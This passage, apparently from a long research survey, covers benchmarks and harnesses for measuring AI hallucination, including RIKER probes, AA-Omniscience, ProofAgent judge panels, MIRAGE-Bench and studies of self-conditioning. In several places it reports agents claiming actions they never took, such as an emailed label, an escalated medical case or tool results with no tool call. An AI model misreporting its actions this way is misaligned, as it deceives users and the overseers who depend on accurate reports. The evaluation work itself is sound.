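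Fabrication usually rose with context length. Of the 26 models that Roig ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at 128,000. All 11 that also ran at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, though the increase for Qwen3 4B was less than a percentage point. As the context grew, GLM 4.6 went from having one of the lowest fabrication rates to inventing answers to more than two-thirds of the probes, which a test on short documents would not have shown.

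None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, but this result partly reflects which models Roig could run. Five models were below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and only one of them, Qwen3 Next, was also tested at 200,000, where it reached 10.25%. The other four, including GLM 4.5, did not support documents of that length.

Seven models had lower fabrication rates at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The drop was large for Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Roig points out that these three were poor models overall and became much worse at finding facts in the longer documents. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 15% of the single-document questions correctly even at the shortest length. A model that can extract so little may also give fewer specific answers when there is nothing to extract, which is not a useful kind of resistance. GLM 4.7, by contrast, was a capable model.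 Its rate fell from 16% to 10%, but rose to 47% at 200,000 tokens.

It is less clear why long documents cause the trouble. In the first study, the shortest set had 110 documents and the longest had 637. The longer set therefore contains many more names, amounts and clauses that resemble the missing ones, and a model may be reporting the pet deposit from the wrong lease. The probes also differed between lengths. Padding the 110 documents with unrelated text would show whether length alone has the same effect. The answer would help someone designing an agent's context decide whether to remove similar documents in particular or text in general.

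### Temperature

Roig compared four temperature settings (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Zero, which many developers choose in the hope of more factual answers, gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 combinations, and a higher setting did in the other 48. Roig concludes that a temperature of zero can increase hallucination for most models.

That conclusion is too strong, because the count compares one temperature with three others combined. If temperature made no difference, a temperature of zero would do best in about a quarter of the combinations. It did best in 42 of them, or 47%, while the other settings averaged 16 each. Zero therefore looks like a reasonable first guess for avoiding fabrication, but not a safe rule for any particular model.

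In any case, a model's overall accuracy rarely differed by more than 3 points between its best and worst temperatures, whereas the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Temperature also made little difference to citations. Fan and colleagues measured an average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at one.

A stronger reason to avoid temperature zero is that models more often got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit, which is not a hallucination but still leaves the user without an answer. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at temperature zero and in 2% at temperature one. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%.

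Hardware mattered even less than temperature, with one exception. At the shortest length, DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 6.35% of the probes on Nvidia chips and 14.38% on AMD chips. Roig suspects that the difference came from the software running the model, which was about two months older on the AMD machines, rather than from the chips. If so, a routine software update could change a model's fabrication rate more than changing the temperature usually does.

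### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig's results show that a model can read documents well and still fail to notice when something isn't there. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 91% of single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the probes and Llama 3.1 70B to 50%. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 97% of the single-document questions right and still invented answers to 28% of the probes.

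The two abilities are somewhat related. The seven models with the lowest fabrication rates all scored above 91% on grounding, and the weakest models tended to do badly on both. Good grounding seems necessary for very low fabrication but far from sufficient. This is the strongest argument for probe questions, because a benchmark with only answerable questions would rate Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air about equal.

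Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes from specific training and that a model's family predicts it better than its size. The Llama 3.1 results support this, with fabrication rates of 40% at 8 billion parameters, 50% at 70 billion and 27% at 405 billion. The GLM family is less consistent. Roig describes its rates as low throughout, but GLM 4.7, the newest member tested, had a rate of 16%, far above GLM 4.5's 1%, a difference that a developer choosing by family name would have missed. The study compared finished models without access to their training, so the training explanation remains a guess.

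### How far these results reach

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to companies and produced both RIKER and the studies. The company has an interest in showing that document question answering needs careful testing, but the scoring follows fixed rules, which leaves little room for bias. Roig plans to release the documents, questions and raw answers so that others can check them. When the study appeared, nobody outside the company had replicated the findings with a different method.

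The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none came from closed families such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The case for scoring finding and inventing separately, and for testing at full document length, is more likely to carry over because it concerns how to test a model, not how good the model is. Newer models are also tested on long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. A judge model marks the answers against a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them, so the pass rate does not measure how often a model fabricates.

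The documents are also tidier than real ones. Every lease comes from a template, every fact has one correct value, and the questions specify the form of the answer. Roig claims only that RIKER sets a minimum, in that a system that fails on such documents will also fail on real ones, but success on them doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

### When the answer is missing from the model

An agent without documents also has to choose whether to answer or decline when it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience*, the recall test from the first section, consists of difficult factual questions with short answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

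Every question here has an answer, which the model may or may not have learned. This makes the test closer to ordinary use, but it gives up two advantages of a probe. One is that a probe can be scored without a judge model. Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed better with human markers than the three other models they tried. Comparing a short reply with a known answer is much easier than checking a citation.

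The other loss is that a wrong answer is no longer certain to be an invention, because the model may have learned a falsehood from its training data. The marking can also be strict. One example in the judge's instructions asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a certain feature. The correct answer is 1.5.0, and a reply of "1.5" is marked incorrect, which adds to the hallucination rate.

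That rate leaves fully correct answers out of its denominator, so it can be high even for a model that answers most questions correctly. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting led Artificial Analysis' accuracy ranking with 57%, and its index was 20. The index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions incorrectly. The remaining 6% were abstentions or partial answers, which means it rarely declined to answer. Wrong answers therefore made up 37 of the 43 percentage points that were not fully correct, a rate of 86%.

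The same arithmetic works for later models. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1 of the test) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

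Fable 5.2's results come from a newer set of 3,000 questions, so only the first three rows are comparable. Even so, progress has been rapid since November 2025, when the best model had an index of 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. A model that always abstains would have come fourth then, but would now be far behind the leaders.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same index but reach it differently. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5.1 had slightly more knowledge than its predecessor, but that its greater tendency to answer cancelled out the gain. Models with the same index can differ much more than this. A model that answers 43% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 43, as does one that never abstains and gets 71.5% right and 28.5% wrong, although users would have very different experiences with the two.

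Leading models differ this much in how often they abstain. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, which means that at most 4% of all their answers were wrong. Neither was among the top three on the index, where third place scored 64, so their accuracy cannot have been above about 66%. They must have abstained or answered only partly on at least roughly a third of the questions, compared with 9% for Fable 5.2.

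### What an abstention costs

Neither style is better for every purpose. A support agent that can pass a question to a colleague loses little by abstaining, while a wrong refund rule may cost the company money. Someone brainstorming quiz questions may prefer a model that guesses. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

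*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

The *AA-Omniscience* index sets *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1, so it rewards answers that are more likely right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues consider lowering the penalty to half a point, which would reward answers with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. A published index therefore ranks models for users who share its penalty. Other users can apply their own penalty to the separate shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers.

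The hallucination rate has no such balance. Abstaining can only lower it, so the safest way to get a low rate is to answer very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. A model that small knows few of the answers to expert-level questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them. Rates are also hard to compare across models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it did not get right. For Fable 5.2, those are 21% of the questions, presumably the hardest ones, while a weaker model's rate also covers many easier questions.

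Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall index of model intelligence, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. A model that always abstained would still score 5 of these 15 points, as many as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

### Invented things and obscure ones

A more serious objection is that a model may decline to answer questions about a made-up person because the name is unfamiliar, yet still guess freely about a real person who rarely appears in its training data. If so, probes about invented things overstate models' resistance.

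Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from their main benchmark of cited claims. The questions fell into seven groups of 50. Art and research each had one group about real but obscure items and another about items that do not exist. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. Both groups in each field used the same question templates, such as who created a work or which journal published a paper. The other three groups, on geography, history and science, mixed extremely obscure facts with invented ones, so they don't allow the same comparison.

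In both art and research, the models tended to abstain on the invented items and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves a few, enough to make the item seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer. Training may also have rewarded guessing, since a guess has some chance of being right. Bang and colleagues had similarly observed in *HalluLens* that models could often detect that an entity did not exist.

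Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect on how often models abstained. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often.

The experiment is small, with 50 questions in each group, and it tests recall rather than reading. But the danger is realistic, because users often ask about a small supplier, a local by-law or a little-read paper, and rarely about things that don't exist. A low fabrication rate on invented names alone is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain when it should.

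The objection applies less to *AA-Omniscience*, whose questions are about real and often obscure facts. It applies partly to RIKER. A question about a non-existent tenant resembles Fan and colleagues' invented items, while a question about a missing pet deposit in a real lease is closer to the obscure ones, because the lease does give the tenant, address and rent. Roig's 2026 results combine the two kinds of probe into one rate. Separate rates would show whether models are also worse at abstaining when the documents contain something close to the answer. If they are, the combined rate depends on how many probes of each kind the test includes.

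### Asking late in a conversation

All these tests use single questions, and most require a brief answer, whereas real users ask follow-up questions and get long replies. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on their short questions than in the long cited answers of their main benchmark. A model that abstains when asked for a single date may still invent one in a long essay. A single-question test may therefore understate how often an agent fabricates in conversation.

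However, the method can also be applied to multi-turn dialogue. Suppose the shop's support agent from the headphones dialogue has a handbook that gives no warranty period for replacement ear pads. The customer asks about this warranty in turn 1 in one set of conversations, and in turn 10 in another, after nine questions that the handbook answers. Any period the agent states is made up. Since the documents and the wording of the warranty question are the same in both sets, the difference between the two fabrication rates shows the effect of the earlier conversation.

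The simulated user must never mention a warranty period, or the agent could repeat it. If the agent brings one up before turn 10, the tester should count the invention at that turn and either leave the conversation out of the comparison or report it separately. Some of the late questions should have answers, to catch an agent that starts to decline everything. A long conversation also makes the context longer, and Roig's results don't establish whether length alone raises fabrication. A further set could test this by replacing the nine exchanges with the same amount of extra handbook text.

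To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a tester would also need about 430 conversations with the question in turn 1 and another 430 with it in turn 10, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Eleven probes repeated eight times would not be enough. Programs can generate both the handbooks and the questions, though, so the main expense is running the agent.

Scoring is harder when the agent talks naturally. RIKER's questions ask for the final answer in a set format so that a program can read it, but customers would not ask for that format. Without it, the agent might reply that ear pads usually have a one-year warranty but that the customer should check. A program that looks for a number would count this reply as an invention, while one that looks for doubt would count it as an abstention. The tester then needs a person or a judge model to decide whether the reply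 is an answer or an abstention, which is a much narrower decision than whether a source supports a claim.

Even a well-placed question reveals only what the agent invents in reply to it. In the headphones dialogue, the customer asked how to return her order, which the handbook explained. The agent told her how, but also claimed to have emailed her a shipping label.

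## The view that resistance belongs to the whole agent and shows only over a full transcript

Neither test described so far would count the invented shipping label. A scorer can catch it only by comparing what the agent said with the log of what it did.

On the third view, hallucination resistance is a property of the complete agent, including its instructions, tools and policies, and testers should score it over a finished conversation. This is because companies deploy the agent rather than the bare model, some invented claims become visible only when a scorer compares several turns, and others cause harm long after the agent makes them. If the customer asks in turn 4 how much money she will get back, the agent may subtract the $10 fee correctly and still give her a false total because of something it invented earlier.

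### Claims about actions

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. For the report to be true, the assistant must have called the email tool, the tool must have returned three messages, and the messages must concern the deadline. The user sees none of this. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) classifies hallucinations in industrial agents. It separates false facts, which a scorer can detect from a single step, from claims to have completed a step that is missing from the log.

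Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted how often 13 agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool. Depending on the model, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Much of it came from the software around the models, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same output. When the software found a final answer, it ended the run without executing the request. Stopping the model after the request would presumably have prevented many of these invented results without changing the model, which is good evidence that the rate is a property of the whole agent.

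Gurram also measured how much an early error affects the final answer. Seven models attempted the same tasks twice, and in one run the software replaced a single detail of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An order number that an agent makes up and passes to its next tool would probably spread in the same way, although the planted details were not inventions. *AgentHallu* accordingly attributes a wrong final answer to the earliest step whose correction would be enough to make the answer right.

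### When a tool returns nothing usable

An agent whose tool has failed is especially likely to have no way to supply a value except by inventing it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance. They forced it to call the right tool and made sure the tool returned nothing usable. With a typical deployment prompt, 97 of 688 replies (14.1%) were dishonest. Of these, 96 gave an invented value and one blamed a made-up restriction.

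The model's honesty depended mainly on whether the tool reported the failure. No replies were dishonest when the output had an error status, but 45.3% were when the status was "ok" and a redaction mark replaced the value. Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as dishonest if it gives the mark itself as the answer, such as telling a customer that her balance is "[REDACTED]". The customer is unlikely to believe this, so the figure overstates how often the model invented something convincing. Requiring the model to declare whether the retrieval had worked before it answered cut the overall rate of dishonest replies to 0.87%.

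*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on real files, real databases and a local web server, with a planned fault in each of 2,100 runs. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered from the faults about equally often (63% and 68%), but Haiku fabricated in 19% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. Agents fabricated in 38% of runs where the fault returned partial data, but they failed honestly in 78% of runs where the system denied permission to open a file.

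In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported the revenue across all rows as $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this a fabrication. Under the definition used here, it is a hallucination only if something in the context showed that rows were missing. Otherwise, as in a retrieval error, the agent accurately reported what it received. Their rates therefore probably overstate how often the agents invented things.

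Cut-off output caused the most trouble in this experiment, but it led to dishonest replies only 3.5% of the time in the test by Sethi and colleagues. In their test, the output broke off before the requested value, so the gap was easy to see. A gap is harder to see when a table is cut off partway, because the remaining rows still add up to a plausible total.

### From a plan to a transcript

These experiments test single tasks. Testing a conversation also requires a user and a way to score many turns together. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, May 2026) presents an open-source harness for this purpose, meaning software that runs a test around an agent. The harness scores an agent from 0 to 10 on task success, hallucination resistance, safety, instruction following and resistance to manipulation. Hallucination resistance means that the agent "avoids unsupported claims, fabricated citations,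 fake policies, or invented tool results".

Before the conversation starts, a planning model reads a description of the agent and its job and plans a series of turns, each aimed at a possible weakness. A simulated user then carries out the plan, adapting it to the agent's replies. For example, it can return in turn 10 to something the agent conceded in turn 3. Its messages pressure the agent through tactics such as urgency or false premises.

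The software saves every message and reply, and any tool calls the developer makes available. It also flags suspicious passages, such as one where the agent says it used a tool but the log contains no such call. Scoring begins only after the last turn, because a reply may look harmless until a later one contradicts it.

Three judges, normally the same language model given strict, lenient or contrary instructions, then read the transcript. The contrary judge looks for hidden faults. For each of the five measures, every judge marks each turn as a pass, a pass without a stated basis, a soft failure, a failure or not applicable. Each judge quotes evidence for its marks and gives the conversation a score from 0 to 10.

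If the highest and lowest scores differ by more than two points, the default threshold in ProofAgent's documentation, the judges see one another's reasons and vote again. Bousetouane's experiments used a stricter setting, in which the judges can debate over several rounds. The final figures for each measure are

score = median of the three judges' scores

confidence = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) ÷ 10

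Suppose the judges score the headphones dialogue for hallucination resistance. The lenient judge gives it 8, partly because the agent was honest about next week's stock. The contrary judge gives it 6, and the strict judge gives it 3 because of the fee and the shipping label. The highest and lowest scores differ by five points, so the judges vote again, but none changes its score. The median is 6 and the confidence is 1 − 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5.

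If the strict judge had given 0, the score would still be 6 and the confidence would fall to 0.2. The median keeps one erratic judge from distorting the score, but it also lets two judges outvote the only one that noticed a fabrication. The second vote is meant to prevent this by showing the others what that judge found. If the judges then give 7, 6 and 5, the score remains 6 and the confidence rises to 0.8. Confidence measures agreement, so it would be close to 1 even if all three judges missed the false label.

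### What the experiments reported

Bousetouane tested agents for four jobs in 25-turn conversations. Each agent used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 as its language model. In one condition, a large model ran the harness, including the judging (Claude Opus 4.7 for the GPT agents and GPT-5.5 for the Claude agents). In the other, Gemma 4B, a model small enough for a personal computer, ran the harness.

The table gives median scores. Bousetouane reports hallucination resistance for each agent model but not for each job, so the rows for single jobs show the overall score, which averages all five measures.

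| Score | GPT-5.5 agent, large judge | GPT-5.5 agent, small judge | Claude agent, large judge | Claude agent, small judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination resistance, all jobs | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Overall, medical triage | 7.8 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Overall, privacy and security | 8.4 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Overall, code generation | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Overall, customer support | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

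Large judges gave the Claude agents 9.0 for hallucination resistance and the GPT agents 8.0, but a different model judged each group, so the gap may reflect the judges. Gemma, which judged both groups, gave each 8.5. According to ProofAgent, users can also expect scores to vary by about half a point between runs when an Anthropic model runs the harness.

The medians may come from very few conversations. Bousetouane describes four conversations in detail, and the two final scores in each exactly match the medians for that agent and job. This would be unlikely if each median summarised many runs.

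One of the four is the customer-support conversation in which the GPT-5.5 agent disclosed billing details inside a fictional scene. Gemma treated the scene as a harmless training example and scored the conversation 9.0. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged four soft failures in the same transcript and scored it 6.6. The 2.4-point difference between the judges is larger than the gap between the two agents on any job. Bousetouane recommends small judges for routine checks and a large one for disputed or high-stakes results.

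### A 6 is not a count

No formula connects the verdicts on single turns to the score from 0 to 10. In the headphones dialogue, a judge would presumably mark turns 1 and 2 as failures and turn 3 as a pass, but the method doesn't specify how those marks lead to a 6. Another agent might get the same score for one dangerous fabrication or for a dozen trivial ones. By contrast, a hallucination rate of 25% means that a quarter of the claims failed. A developer could get a similar measure from the saved verdicts by publishing the share of failed turns, which is two out of three here.

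The boundaries between the five measures are also loose. In Bousetouane's medical example, the agent said it had escalated a case and added a clinical note, but the log contained neither action. This is a clear invention, yet the published finding lists reductions in safety and manipulation resistance, not in hallucination resistance. In the code-generation example, the agent revealed the structure of some protected data. The judges lowered its hallucination resistance, among other measures, although Bousetouane describes the fault as a disclosure, not an invention. A developer who read only the hallucination score could miss the false medical claims in the first example and see a penalty for a leak in the second.

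These loose boundaries matter most when a company uses the score as a threshold. An earlier version of ProofAgent's documentation sets a default minimum of 5 for hallucination resistance, and an agent that scores lower fails certification whatever its other scores. The headphones agent, with its 6, would clear that minimum even though it charged a customer an invented fee and told her about an email it never sent.

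### What the judges can check

The judges compare the agent's claims with the documents that the developer supplies. This works well for a refund rule in a shop's handbook, but less well when a legal agent describes a court ruling that no supplied document mentions. Unlike the judge in *HALLUHARD*, these judges don't look up outside facts, so they have to rely on their underlying model's knowledge or mark the claim down as unsupported. If the developer supplies no documents, recent versions of the tool cap the hallucination resistance score at 8.

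Invented actions raise a similar problem. A simple connection passes on only the agent's text, so the judges have no log to compare with its words. The fuller connection includes tool calls, but the example in the earlier documentation records only each tool's name and arguments. This shows that the shop's agent looked up an order, but the judges would also need what the tool returned to check whether the agent reported the delivery date correctly.

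Gurram's results show how much this evidence matters. Three judge models scored the runs with the planted error. They were given descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the correct values. By their scores, wrong answers increased by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22 points when scored by a program that had the correct values. Kaynar and colleagues had two judge models classify how agents had behaved, and the models agreed on 67% of runs. The same models agreed on 94% when they compared the final answers with known correct ones.

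Ordinary code can detect some fabrications without a judge. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output and recalculates totals where it can. Together with a second language model that supervised each step, the monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. A similar check could have caught the missing clinical note by searching the log for a call, but it couldn't detect whether the agent had summarised a policy fairly.

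The judge model may not see the full transcript. According to the earlier documentation, the software drops the oldest turns when a conversation is too long for the judge. The published commands for the small judge set a limit of 12,000 tokens, and the documentation's figures leave about half of that for the transcript. Over 25 turns, that is about 240 tokens, or 180 words, for each message and reply together. If an agent writes longer replies, its early turns could be dropped, including the one in which it first mentioned an invented fee.

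ProofAI LLC, which develops the tool, holds the copyright and offers a hosted version for businesses. Bousetouane is the tool's original author. The paper checks its small judge against larger models, not against people, so its evidence that the scores are accurate comes from inside the project. But the code is open, so others can run the test with their own judges.

### What the record is good for

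The saved record is the strongest part of the method because, unlike a percentage alone, it lets an agent's developer trace a low score to the turn that caused it, read the quoted evidence and decide whether the judge was right. If the agent reported sending an email that it never sent, the fault may lie in the instructions, the email tool or the software that connects them, and the record helps the developer work out which.

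A stronger judge can also rescore the same transcript later, as happened with the customer-support agent. Because the transcript is unchanged, any difference in the score comes from the judge and not from the agent's behaviour. Running both again would mix the two effects. The harness tests the whole assembled agent, so a developer can change one part and repeat the test. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, July 2026) does this by changing the context.

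A conversation with a simulated user is harder to repeat exactly than a quiz. If a new version of the agent scores higher, it may have improved, or the simulated user may have asked it easier questions. Running several conversations with each version would reduce this uncertainty, and reporting the spread of their scores would show how much remained.

### Freezing the moment of decision

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *MIRAGE-Bench* by testing one decision at a time. They ran agents on websites, in simulated offices and on coding and customer-service tasks until an agent reached a moment likely to provoke a hallucination. They saved the agent's full context at that point and asked different models for the next action, so every model faced the same situation with the same history.

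An action can be unfaithful to the task instructions, to the history of the run or to what the agent currently observes. A judge model gives 2 points for a faithful action and 0 for a hallucinated one. An incomplete action gets 1 point, for instance if the agent keeps searching for a field that doesn't exist without either inventing it or reporting that it is missing. The hallucination rate is the share of decisions that the judge scores 0, so it has a direct meaning, unlike a 6 from the panel.

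Among the models that completed the test, the rate ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. The type of situation mattered more than the model. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of cases where the user's goal was impossible, but never when the only difficulty was a distracting pop-up.

The models often acted as if whatever they needed was there. If a required button was missing from the page, they might try to click it anyway. If a colleague had not replied to a message, they might make up the reply and continue. In one case, an agent had to send password information to Mark Johnson, but the page still showed its chat with Mike Chen. The agent acted as if the page had changed and sent Mark's information to Mike. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for open-ended chat encourages models to fill gaps with plausible guesses.

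Clicking a missing button is an action rather than a statement, so under the definition used here it is a hallucination only if the agent also states that the button exists, perhaps in its written reasoning or in a report to the user. The benchmark's rate covers more than such statements. It is little guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose moments when agents tend to fail. It is also limited to models from 2024 and 2025.

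A test that freezes the conversation at one decision can't show what the agent does next. The agent might notice that it is in the wrong chat and apologise, or it might tell its user that Mark has received the message. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend that future tests let the agent continue. The two methods could also be combined. A tester who finds the false shipping label in a saved transcript could freeze the conversation just before that reply and run it 100 times with each of several models. The share of runs in which the agent again claims to have sent the email would give each model's rate for that one fabrication.

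## Do agents invent more as a conversation goes on?

In the headphones conversation, the agent invented a $10 fee and, one turn later, a shipping label. Rerunning the conversation from just before the label wouldn't show whether the fee made the agent more likely to invent the label.

One reason to expect agents to invent more as a conversation goes on is that a language model learns to write a likely continuation of the text it receives. If that text includes errors from earlier replies, a likely continuation may contain errors too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-conditioning.

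The claim is about the rate of hallucination per turn. A longer conversation is more likely to contain a hallucination even if that rate is constant, but self-conditioning would make one more likely at turn 20 than at turn 2.

### Three turns with citations

In *HALLUHARD*, the share of cited claims that failed rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, while the share of failed replies fell in coding. Fan and colleagues plot these rates without printing the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. They attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own mistakes, because they often saw the same wrong citation in several turns. For research questions, they counted how many incorrect first-turn references reappeared later.

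| Model | Wrong references in turn 1 | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) reappeared, too few to explain much of a rise on their own. The judge checked up to 1,000 claims from the second and third turns of each model's research conversations, and Opus repeated only ten wrong references in them. If earlier mistakes do drive the increase, it must be mostly by making new ones more likely.

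A model may repeat a false reference because of the conversation history or because it learned the error in training. A model that has learned the wrong author for a paper would probably give the same author in a fresh conversation. Asking for the reference in several separate conversations would help to distinguish the two causes. If the model names a different paper in each conversation but repeats the same one within a conversation, the history is probably responsible.

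The questions also change over a conversation. The simulated user's follow-ups may ask for details that rarely appear in training data, which would raise the failure rate even if the model's earlier replies had no effect. Fan and colleagues could check this by rewriting the third-turn questions from their existing conversations to stand alone and asking each one at the start of a new conversation.

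### Why the coding rate fell

Coding conversations also contain the model's earlier mistakes, so if self-conditioning were the only factor, hallucinations should rise there too. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the task narrowing. A user first asks for a whole program, then wants one function fixed or one unusual case handled, which leaves less room for invented code.

The scoring rule may contribute, because one invention fails the whole reply, and shorter replies have fewer chances to contain one. If each function call has a 2% chance of being invented, a program with 20 calls fails 33% of the time, and a correction with five calls fails about 10% of the time. The failure rate per reply drops by more than two-thirds, even though the model is just as likely to invent any given call.

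### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the questions don't get harder from turn to turn. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

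All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also declined in later turns, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures.

That decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors accumulating in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy falls from the first turn even when every past answer is correct, the cause must be something other than past mistakes, such as length. Any further drop when some past answers are wrong comes from the errors, because the histories differ only in their error rate.

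Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a correct history, and it fell further when more of the history consisted of planted errors that looked like the model's own. Larger models handled length better, and very large ones such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained almost perfect after a correct history. Size did not help with the planted errors, and even these models got worse after a faulty history.

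Qwen3 models that reason before answering were the exception, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models less likely to continue a pattern. They also note that the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. This is harmless when adding numbers, but a support agent often has to refer back, for instance to identify which order a customer means.

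This is the clearest evidence that past errors can cause later ones. However, a wrong total is a calculation error, not an invention, and the model cannot abstain in this task. The researchers also examined annotated failures of more realistic agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

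### Repeating an error and making a new one

In the adding task, every turn requires a new answer, so the model can't copy an old one. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested a task where copying is possible. They asked a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked the same question again, with up to ten such wrong answers in the history.

For three small open-weight models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10% to 42% after one planted mistake and by 24% to 62% after five. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, 75% to 99% of wrong answers matched the planted one after ten planted mistakes, depending on the model. About a third would match if a model picked among the three wrong options at random.

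Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost accuracy on spatial problems, even though it reasoned before answering. *Contextual Drag* (2026) suggests that a wrong draft in the context may hurt a model's performance even when the model recognizes that the draft is wrong. In its experiments, models solved number puzzles with a wrong draft in the context. In the cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still performed much worse.

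The two kinds of experiment correspond to different faults in the headphones dialogue. When the agent mentions the fee again, it repeats an earlier error, much like a model repeating a planted answer. When it claims to have sent a label, it makes a new error after an old one. The evidence for repetition is strong but comes from an artificial situation, since few customers ask the same question ten times and accept the same wrong answer each time. New errors matter more for the claim that agents invent more with each turn, and the best evidence for them comes from arithmetic tasks.

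### The same question, with and without a dialogue

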